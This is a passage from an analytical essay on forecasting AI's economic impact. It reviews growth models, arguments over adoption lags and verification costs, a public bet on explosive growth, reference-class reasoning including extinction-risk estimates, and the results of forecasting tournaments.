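|---|---|
| 41 (the pace since 1950) | 2.4% a year |
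| 20 | 5.1% a year |
| 10 | 10.4% a year |
| 5 | 21.9% a year |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that workers' effective productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since 1950, which is close to the 41-year row. To get double-digit growth, AI would have to automate human work about four times as fast as machines have since then.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* presents a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Timing explains part of the apparent conflict between this result and weak links. In the 100-task example, freeing 30 tasks roughly doubles output if the workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth would pass 20 percent a year if that doubling took less than four years.

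### Objections to the weak-links model

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It expects robots to do general work about as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade. σ would then stop mattering, because the remaining weak links, such as energy, would no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to go on doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The prediction about robots extrapolates from benchmarks of cognitive work, on which AI has rapidly caught up with people. The main dispute is whether physical work will follow the same curve, which those benchmarks can't settle.

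Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, regards the model as a good account of past automation but sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas help all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but inventors would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. For instance, once half of the tasks in the 100-task example are free, improving all the others by 10 percent raises output by 10 percent, while improving the free ones further adds nothing.

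Coey also doubts that the model's parameters would stay the same, which amounts to the Lucas critique applied to research. Jones and Tonetti assume that

new ideas = constant × (research spending)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ,

with λ = 1 and φ = −2. The negative φ means that new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. Coey suggests that AI could raise both numbers by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. It would not take much. Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), which is one-third under these assumptions. If φ rose from −2 to −1, the fraction would be one-half, and Φ for the whole economy would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually. It might still take decades, because in the computer-industry simulation Φ is about 2 and the explosion takes about 40 years.

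Two of his other suggestions concern the human tasks. One is to add digital workers whose number grows with investment instead of with the birth rate. The other is to let people and AI do a task together, so that better AI also makes the person faster at it. Either change would loosen the main constraint on growth. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and he doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

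### AI as a normal technology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. In practice firms often wait, as the owners of steam-powered mills did. This delay is the subject of the best-known essay on continuity, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species whose arrival would make earlier experience irrelevant.

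*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan illustrates them with programming in slides of the same name. Language models that can write code are the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps for themselves. In adaptation, people would come to expect software tailored to them, which would require whole industries to change.

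Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention that for nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone used them. Use rose sharply when ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. The capability already existed, but people had lacked a convenient product for using it.

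The last stage is usually the slowest because it can depend on many people agreeing to change the same thing. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous costs of this are now apparent, and no airline or airport can modernise the system alone.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a reading that was common among readers of the essay, that it predicted AI progress would stall. They say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They extend the argument to self-improving AI, because many of the obstacles lie outside the software. An AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still have no authority to sign an airline's contracts or change a safety regulation. In 2025 they also thought self-improving AI was nowhere close, but their economic argument doesn't depend on that.

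The thesis is difficult to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it almost tautological for readers who already share their view of how technology affects society. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political and institutional choices. They do give an example of how poorly capabilities predict social effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which he accepted, his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is only one forecaster, and social effects that are hard to predict could also arrive faster than expected.

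*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task, nearly every task or all but 3 percent. We should expect a slow start in all three cases, so we can't use one to work out which case we are in.

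### Can AI do the work of diffusion?

Past technologies spread slowly partly because spreading them took skilled labour, and spreading AI still does. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers use AI recommendations about pesticides. If AI can do an engineer's job, it can presumably do much of this work too, and a company could provide a digital engineer for every farm. Farmers could also learn to use the software faster, because they can ask it how it works.

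The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is probably that diffusion is the bottleneck but won't stay slow. Installing the software is only part of the delay, though. Even if an AI agent set it up in an afternoon, a farmer might still want to spend a growing season comparing one field that follows the recommendations with one that doesn't. A bolder neighbour could skip the trial, prosper and buy the cautious farmer's land, but farms don't change hands quickly either.

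The objection should therefore be strongest where one organisation can decide for itself and see the results soon, as with the software company that handed much of its code review to AI within ten months. It should be weaker for air traffic control, where AI could draft a new system but governments, airlines and controllers would all have to accept it.

### The cost of checking

AI may also create a delay that computers mostly avoided. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that a spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake but doesn't invent arithmetic, and that a search engine may return irrelevant sources but doesn't make them up. AI can produce work that is wrong and looks right. Someone who is accountable for the result has to check it, and often needs the same expertise as for doing the work. Frey calls this the verification tax:

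time saved = drafting time saved − checking time.

If a lawyer takes four hours to write a motion, and AI drafts one in minutes that she can check in an hour, she saves nearly three hours. If she has to reconstruct the whole argument to be sure of it, she may save nothing. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for an emergency court filing that contained fabricated citations, which opposing counsel found after the firm's own review had missed them.

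Frey contrasts two studies. In customer support, where tasks are standard and errors are easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, and by much more for novices. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. The 19 percent figure is probably out of date, since the programmers used tools from early 2025 and today's are far better, but AI may continue to help more with work that is easy to check.

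Better AI will make fewer mistakes, and AI can check other AI's work, as it does at the software company. But rules require some checks. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language with traditional legal research. Lawyers in that court have to do the research until the judge changes the rule, however accurate the software becomes. Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, and then find in ten or twenty years that too few people know enough to check the drafts.

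### Five conditions for double-digit growth, and a bet

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. In the weak-links table, that rate corresponds to AI freeing half of the remaining human tasks in somewhat more than 20 years.

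They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Many people who would accept a forecast of 15 percent growth might hesitate if asked whether they expected to be about eight times as rich by 2041.

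Moll and Imas show that a standard textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, and that all five would have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
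5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The assumption about spending is the least obvious, but Hulten's theorem shows why it matters. If AI-made services account for 30 percent of spending and their productivity rises by 50 percent a year, they add 15 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 5 percent, the same improvement adds only 2.5 points. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle describes how this happened to earlier technologies. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. The British economy could not function without electricity, yet electricity generation makes up only about 2 percent of GDP. Coyle expects AI's share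 to shrink in the same way, while spending shifts to things such as human relationships.

The cyber assumption has a counterpart in the theory of weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also speed up its harms, because an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

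The five conditions aren't independent, since AI that can automate research can probably automate much else. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent, which gives 33 percent if each is 80 percent likely, would probably understate the chance that all five hold. It's also not clear that double-digit growth needs all five. In the weak-links table, automating half of the remaining human tasks within ten years gives growth of about 10 percent a year, even if people invent things no faster than before.

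Moll bet on his view in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. He and Andrew Ho will pay a total of $240,000 if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay them a total of $60,000. At these odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

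A rebound from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, growth would be 15.6 percent, but only the 4 percent rise above the earlier peak of 100 would count for the bet. The population figure includes only people, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

The odds show only that Moll puts the chance below 20 percent, and perhaps far below. The other side's stake is harder to read as a probability, because money would matter less to the winners if everyone were getting rich that quickly. The bet also covers only the next seven years. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation, income can become infinite before 2060, but growth in 2033 is still below 10 percent, so Moll would collect his $10,000.

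## Does transformative AI fall outside every reference class?

AI that could replace people throughout research, management and government would differ from steam engines and computers in a way that affects both growth and politics. If it arrives, forecasters will have good reason to distrust historical growth rates and adoption lags, but that alone won't be enough to predict what will happen instead.

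The argument that no past case applies has three steps:

1. In every earlier technological change, people remained the scarce input and did the adapting. Factories could buy more motors, but someone still had to design the buildings, run the machines and write the safety rules.
2. AI that could do the work of researchers, managers and officials would remove this common feature, because anyone who wanted more such workers could buy more computers.
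3. All past outcomes depended on people being scarce, so they can't show what happens when people are not.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some essential tasks for decades, so in effect they reject the second step. Someone who accepts that step can still doubt the third, because AI might resemble earlier changes in other ways that matter.

### If investment could produce workers

A country can use its savings to buy more tractors but not more farmers, which limits its growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit. Suppose workers receive 70 percent of an economy's income. Doubling only the machines raises output by about 23 percent, because the same people have to run them. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can double machines and workers together, which doubles output, and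 then use the extra output to double both again.

If some of the new workers do research, technology improves too, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth would accelerate even if doubling all the inputs raised output by only about 60 percent, because better technology would make up the rest.

They also consider a less favourable case in which technology never improves. Growth still exceeds 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if

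cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7).

An economy that invests a fifth of its output could afford about $15,000 per worker. Computing power equal to a human brain cost about that much in 2023, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain could perform ten times as many, in which case 2023 prices were too high for explosive growth. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. But the calculation assumes that software uses its hardware as well as the brain does, and it leaves out the cost of robots.

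Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth once AI can do most or all of the work that people do:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | 10–33% |
| AI isn't dependable enough to work unsupervised | 10–33% |
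| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research yields less than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer some things made or done by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 percent) if human-level AI arrives this century. Multiplying the chances that each of the nine objections fails, as if they were independent, gives 9 to 57 percent. They think the objections tend to fail together, because AI good enough to get around one obstacle could probably get around others.

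Erdil and Besiroglu accept the objection about earlier technologies as a general rule. They wouldn't expect cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth, for instance. They make an exception for AI because almost every standard growth model gives a substantial chance of an explosion once investment can produce labour. But economists built these models to explain economies in which labour was scarce, and if no past case shows what happens when it stops being scarce, the models are untested under that condition too. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this and give it as a reason against high confidence. The lack of a precedent therefore weakens the forecast of explosive growth as well as the forecast of steady growth.

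The centuries before about 1800 may be a partial precedent, because higher output then produced more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu count the long acceleration of growth in that period as support for their model, though the ancient data are poor. But the extra workers were people, who took years to grow up and could reorganise farms and workshops themselves.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use past cases for parts of the problem. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since early farming, and one new obstacle, slower population growth, has appeared in that time. From that single obstacle they calculate a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower this estimate after looking at land, energy and capital in detail. For regulation, they look at England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines,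 blueprints and workers between the 1780s and the 1840s, until Parliament gave up and repealed the bans. This is decent evidence that a government struggles to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about rules at home, since the Electric Lighting Act did discourage investment in British power stations.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The same argument applies to institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states mostly give people some of what they want. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave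 states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

AI could remove these reasons one at a time, without a sudden jump in ability or an AI system seeking power. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Suppose a government gets 90 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. If a tenth of its people strike or emigrate, it loses 9 dollars. If AI companies instead pay 90 dollars and people pay 10, the same protest costs the government 1 dollar. People can still vote, but the government loses less revenue if it ignores them.

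Past data can't show forecasters how much of institutions' good behaviour came from needing people because, as Kulveit and colleagues write of that need, "we have never seen its absence". American factories in the 1920s raised wages and hired high-school graduates partly because they needed reliable staff. Anyone who concludes from such episodes that workers eventually share in the gains from a new technology is assuming that employers will still need them.

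Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent, the "rentier state", which lives on income from a source such as oil. Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and police. Norway also grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry. If so, countries that are already democratic when AI arrives have a better chance of staying democratic than the rentier states suggest.

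*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes people's loss of influence worse. People have fought over new technologies in the past, and they may react to AI's expected effects in advance. A rumour can ruin a sound bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take people's jobs could start political movements and conflicts while the jobs still exist.

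The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so the history of resistance to technology is good evidence only for the period when people are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government while the government depends less on them. Neither side estimates how often resistance has succeeded, which a forecaster would need to know to choose between them.

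### When does the outside view apply?

Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, debated this question in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Their blog posts later became a book. Hanson wrote that growth has long come partly from loops in which companies' tools help other companies make better tools, and that some sets of tools are unusually good at improving one another. On this view, AI that improves AI would be an extreme case of a familiar process.

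Hanson also expected a large change, but he predicted its size and speed from a reference class of four earlier changes: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked well for questions such as how long Christmas shopping takes, where a forecaster has a dozen past cases and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. When the underlying causes change enough, he preferred what he called the weak inside view, in which the forecaster looks for the largest change in the causes and predicts the direction of its effect without giving a precise figure. He used it to predict that progress would speed up.

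Hanson's class passes half of Yudkowsky's test. AI is probably at least as similar to the animal brain or the factory as they are to each other, but mainly because they have so little in common. The class also has only four cases. The weakness of Yudkowsky's method is vagueness. A prediction that progress will speed up is correct whether growth rises by half a percentage point or a hundredfold, so it doesn't help anyone plan.

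Others in the discussion pointed out that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal or food to end economic growth, and that a forecaster who ignored the details and assumed the usual growth rate would have done better. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons, powered flight or the Moon landing from the fact that they had never happened before. The past was a poor guide to whether these achievements would happen but a good guide to economic growth afterwards, because none of them changed the long-run trend. People who accept that very capable AI is coming can therefore still reasonably expect ordinary growth. To expect otherwise, they need a reason why AI would change the trend when aeroplanes did not, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's point about labour.

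### How often are "unique" cases unique?

Planners often think their case is unique when it isn't. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how unique their project was and therefore how hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1 to 9). The ratings had no significant link with delays or with the benefits delivered, though only 38 projects had data on benefits.

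The managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique to excuse an overrun. The 219 projects also came from the 34 of 365 organisations approached that had suitable records and were willing to share them. The link between perceived uniqueness and cost therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the belief caused the overruns.

The evidence that managers are wrong about uniqueness is stronger. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, took the 59 projects rated seven or more for uniqueness and looked for similar ones in a database of 6,219 others. In every case, someone in the same organisation or industry had done something similar. One manager had rated the installation of a standard warehouse software package a ten. His company had installed it in nearly 1,000 other places, but never in the Czech Republic.

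None of the 59 projects was unique, so the true share of such claims that are correct is probably below 5 percent. Applying this figure to claims about AI requires putting them in the same reference class as claims about warehouse software. People did the work in every project in the database, so it could not contain a case in which people were no longer needed.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues also compared IT projects with 22 other project types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. They found that IT has a distinct cost risk, mainly because of its extreme overruns. Although a single IT project is rarely unlike all other IT projects, IT projects as a group differ from bridges and tunnels. AI could likewise be the first member of a new group.

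A project that is new as a whole can still have familiar parts. Nobody had put people on the Moon before the Apollo programme, but according to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, NASA's leaders objected when people called it exceptional, because the necessary knowledge and materials already existed. They raised their engineers' estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion to allow for the unknown, and the programme stayed within its budget.

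A loosely similar class can also provide a minimum estimate. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. Flyvbjerg thought he couldn't help, but the official suggested using the cost overruns Flyvbjerg had found for roads, tunnels and railways as a minimum, on the assumption that nuclear work would be riskier, and correcting the figure later. Electricity's effect on growth could be a minimum for AI only if AI were sure to raise growth at least as much, and Acemoglu's forecast for AI is far below electricity's contribution.

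### Reference class tennis

When many classes are available, people can choose one that supports the conclusion they already hold. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One participant in an online discussion had classed the arrival of superintelligent AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. Hanson's class of brains, humans, farming and industry leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Both sides can keep proposing classes without learning anything about AI.

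Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to make the choice visible by calculating results for many classes at once. The question was how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction. These are the average estimates for four of the classes, over fifty years:

| Reference class | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more intelligent species | 6.7% |
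| Humanity facing an invention that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Humanity facing the kinds of AI system that existed in 2023 | 0.07% |
| Humanity facing known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |

The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. The estimates also depend on the averaging method. For the class of species, a geometric mean gives 0.5 percent instead of 6.7 percent. Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

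Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not very damaging, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and the table shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. For example, someone who puts the risk at several percent is probably relying on what humans did to other large animals. Knowing this helps us understand their argument, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison is good.

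In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" because it had come to cover too many methods, including reference class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Studies of road budgets support reference class forecasting, but they don't support dismissing a prediction because it sounds like science fiction. Someone who expects 2 percent growth because the United States has had it for 150 years is extending a trend, and should defend that method on its own merits.

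Much of the initial distrust of claims about AI comes from how strange they sound. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests turning the feeling that a claim is "too wild" into a starting probability. For instance, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain how the company differs from the vast majority of start-ups, which never come close.

The starting point is harder to choose for AI. If human history will last 100,000 centuries, the starting chance that this one is the most important is 1 in 100,000. Davidson's base-rate framework gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100. These are probabilities of different events, but people use both to decide how sceptical to be of the same forecast.

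### Three calculations

The choice of class matters as much for growth. Each calculation below applies Laplace's law, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), to a different class.

**Calculation A: years with explosive growth.** The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and never by 30 percent. Laplace's rule of succession therefore puts the chance for next year at 1/202, or 0.5 percent. Counting each country's years separately would add some successes to the class. For example, Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 as new oil fields came into production.

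**Calculation B: changes of growth mode.** Farming and industry make two changes in about 10,000 years, which gives 3/10,002, or 0.03 percent a year.

**Calculation C** counts the major technologies that coincided with a change of growth mode. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Four of them (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory system) arrived around one of the two changes. Laplace's rule of succession then gives (4 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 19 percent. Counting only plants and steam gives 12 percent. Freitas-Groff, using other lists of inventions, put the chance that a major invention transforms society at between 1 and 18 percent.

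| Calculation | Successes and trials | Result | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 200 years | 0.5% per year | about 5% |
| B | 2 in 10,000 years | 0.03% per year | 0.3% |
| C | 4 in 24 technologies | 19% per technology | 2% to 10% |

Calculation A gives a higher yearly chance than B, even though A includes no successes, because 200 years without an event are much weaker evidence against a high yearly chance than 10,000 years with only two. The 0.5 percent depends almost entirely on Laplace's assumption about what to believe before seeing any data.

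B and C give different results mainly because they estimate different probabilities, so both can be right. B gives the chance for a year picked at random from the past 10,000, most of which had no major new technology. C gives the chance once such a technology has arrived, without specifying a period. Similarly, a house is unlikely to flood in a given year, but a flood is much more likely if a pipe has just burst.

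To convert C into a yearly chance, a forecaster has to assume how long the effects might take to appear. Spread evenly over 20 years, 19 percent is about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent over ten years. Spread over a century, it is about 0.2 percent a year, or 2 percent over ten years. This assumption is a forecast of the adoption lag, which AI might change.

The calculations also count different events. A counts only growth of at least 30 percent a year, whereas industrialization eventually brought growth of a few percent. C includes technologies that coincided with a change of mode, whether or not they caused it. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800, which suggests that it contributed little to the start of industrialization. The arithmetic in all three calculations is correct, but the choice of which one to report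 largely determines the answer.

### What follows if no class fits

A forecaster might reject all of these classes because people were scarce in every one. Doing so removes the usual reason to expect 2 percent growth, but it doesn't justify expecting 30 percent. Any forecast then has to come from an inside view, such as a growth model or an account of how governments behave when they don't need taxpayers.

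Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the heavier burden of argument is on the people they call transformationalists, who believe that human-level AI will profoundly change society. To defend the strongest version of this view, that the change is inevitable, supporters have to show that machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that long-range predictions of technology can work, and that progress will continue along its present path. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal production into a law of progress that would reach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A weaker version, that the change is only likely, has less to prove.

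Sceptics who only doubt that growth will explode can point to gaps in the case for it, but those who predict that growth will stay near 2 percent need a reason to group AI with electricity and computers. In particular, they need to explain why the comparison holds even though AI, unlike those technologies, could make up for the scarcity of people.

Starting from ignorance doesn't settle the probability either, because the answer depends on how the forecaster lists the possible outcomes, much as it depended on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who knows nothing might give explosive growth a 50 percent chance if the only outcomes listed are that growth explodes or that it doesn't, but a 20 percent chance if the list is collapse, stagnation, steady growth, moderate acceleration and explosion.

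Without a reference class, it is reasonable to forecast a wide range of growth rates, from slower than today's to many times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu's 33 to 66 percent probability of explosive growth is compatible with such a range, but they base it on growth models, and it should fall if those models turn out to be poor guides. Anyone who gives explosive growth even odds only because AI has no precedent has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't give even odds to a collapse.

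## How have forecasts that lean on the past done so far?

Forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly have been wrong. In 2022, some of the world's most accurate forecasters gave AI only a small chance of reaching several milestones that it reached within three years. The important forecasts are about what AI will do to the economy. They rely on the past just as heavily, but nobody can check them yet. Most economists now expect AI to improve greatly and economic growth to stay almost unchanged, so the poor record of capability forecasts doesn't by itself count against their growth forecasts.

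### What AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants worked in teams, argued with each other and revised their forecasts on 172 questions, some of which run to 2100.

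By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the chances that each group gave to four AI results that did occur:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
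| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each result less likely than not, but the experts' forecasts were closer. Dividing the experts' probability by the other group's shows how strongly a result favours the experts' view of AI. For the Olympiad, the ratio is 8.6% to 2.3%, or about 3.7. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. They weren't independent, because AI's faster-than-expected progress affected all four. Together they are therefore closer to one piece of evidence, with a ratio between 2 and 4, than to four.

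The superforecasters' caution came partly from a base rate. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* summarises the arguments the teams wrote down. Those who expected slow progress noted that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. When others pointed to recent advances, they replied that a few good years should count for less than the longer record. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could, among other things, pass a demanding two-hour conversation test was 2060, while the experts' was 2046.

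The superforecasters also expected slow growth in spending on AI training, one of the causes of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts their forecast at 6 to 11 percent a year, compared with 34 to 91 percent from the research group Epoch AI. Over five years, spending would rise by about 70 percent at the superforecasters' highest rate and more than quadruple at Epoch's lowest.

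Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This may be partly because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Expecting little change would have worked well for these technologies, which depend on building expensive plants, though it was a mistake for AI benchmarks. AI's effect on the economy depends on both kinds of progress, because better software can arrive quickly but firms also have to build and reorganise things to use it.

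Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes part of the rules' success to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Forecasts that lean on the past therefore do well on most questions, but their good average score is less useful if the few questions they get wrong are the important ones.

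Forecasters did better once they had seen AI speed up and had to look only about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a later survey's median forecasts with the scores AI systems reached in 2025. Forecasters predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 percent. They predicted 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

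### Growth above 15 percent

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that world output in some year before 2100 would be more than 15 percent above its previous peak. The median estimate was 2.75 percent among superforecasters, 19 percent among all experts, and 25 percent among AI experts.

Only five AI experts answered that question, so the 25 percent is a poor guide to what the field thought. When the institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5 percent. All experts together gave 10 percent and superforecasters 3 percent. ChatGPT came out during this survey, which makes the lower figures more surprising. However, respondents had no reward for accuracy this time.

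Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as growth above 15 percent in some year. The median answer among AI experts was 15 percent, three times their median for the longer period to 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because every year before 2070 is also before 2100. If each person had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too, so at least some people contradicted themselves. Superforecasters made a smaller error of the same kind, with 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100. Even skilled forecasters seem to have had no settled view of an event so far outside their experience, and the wording of the question changed their answers.

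These answers also show roughly where the groups disagreed. Superforecasters put the chance of AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, or has a comparable effect, at 13 percent by 2070, and experts as a whole put it at 25 percent. If growth above 15 percent requires such AI, dividing the probability of that growth by the probability of the AI gives the chance of the growth once the AI exists. This is about 29 percent for superforecasters (3.8/13) and 64 percent for experts (16/25). Experts thus thought the AI was about twice as likely to arrive, and about twice as likely to produce such growth if it did. The division is only approximate because it uses medians of inconsistent answers.

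### Months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side in the tournament had materially changed the other's mind. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38 percent, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35 percent. The superforecasters' estimates did not move much closer to the experts'.

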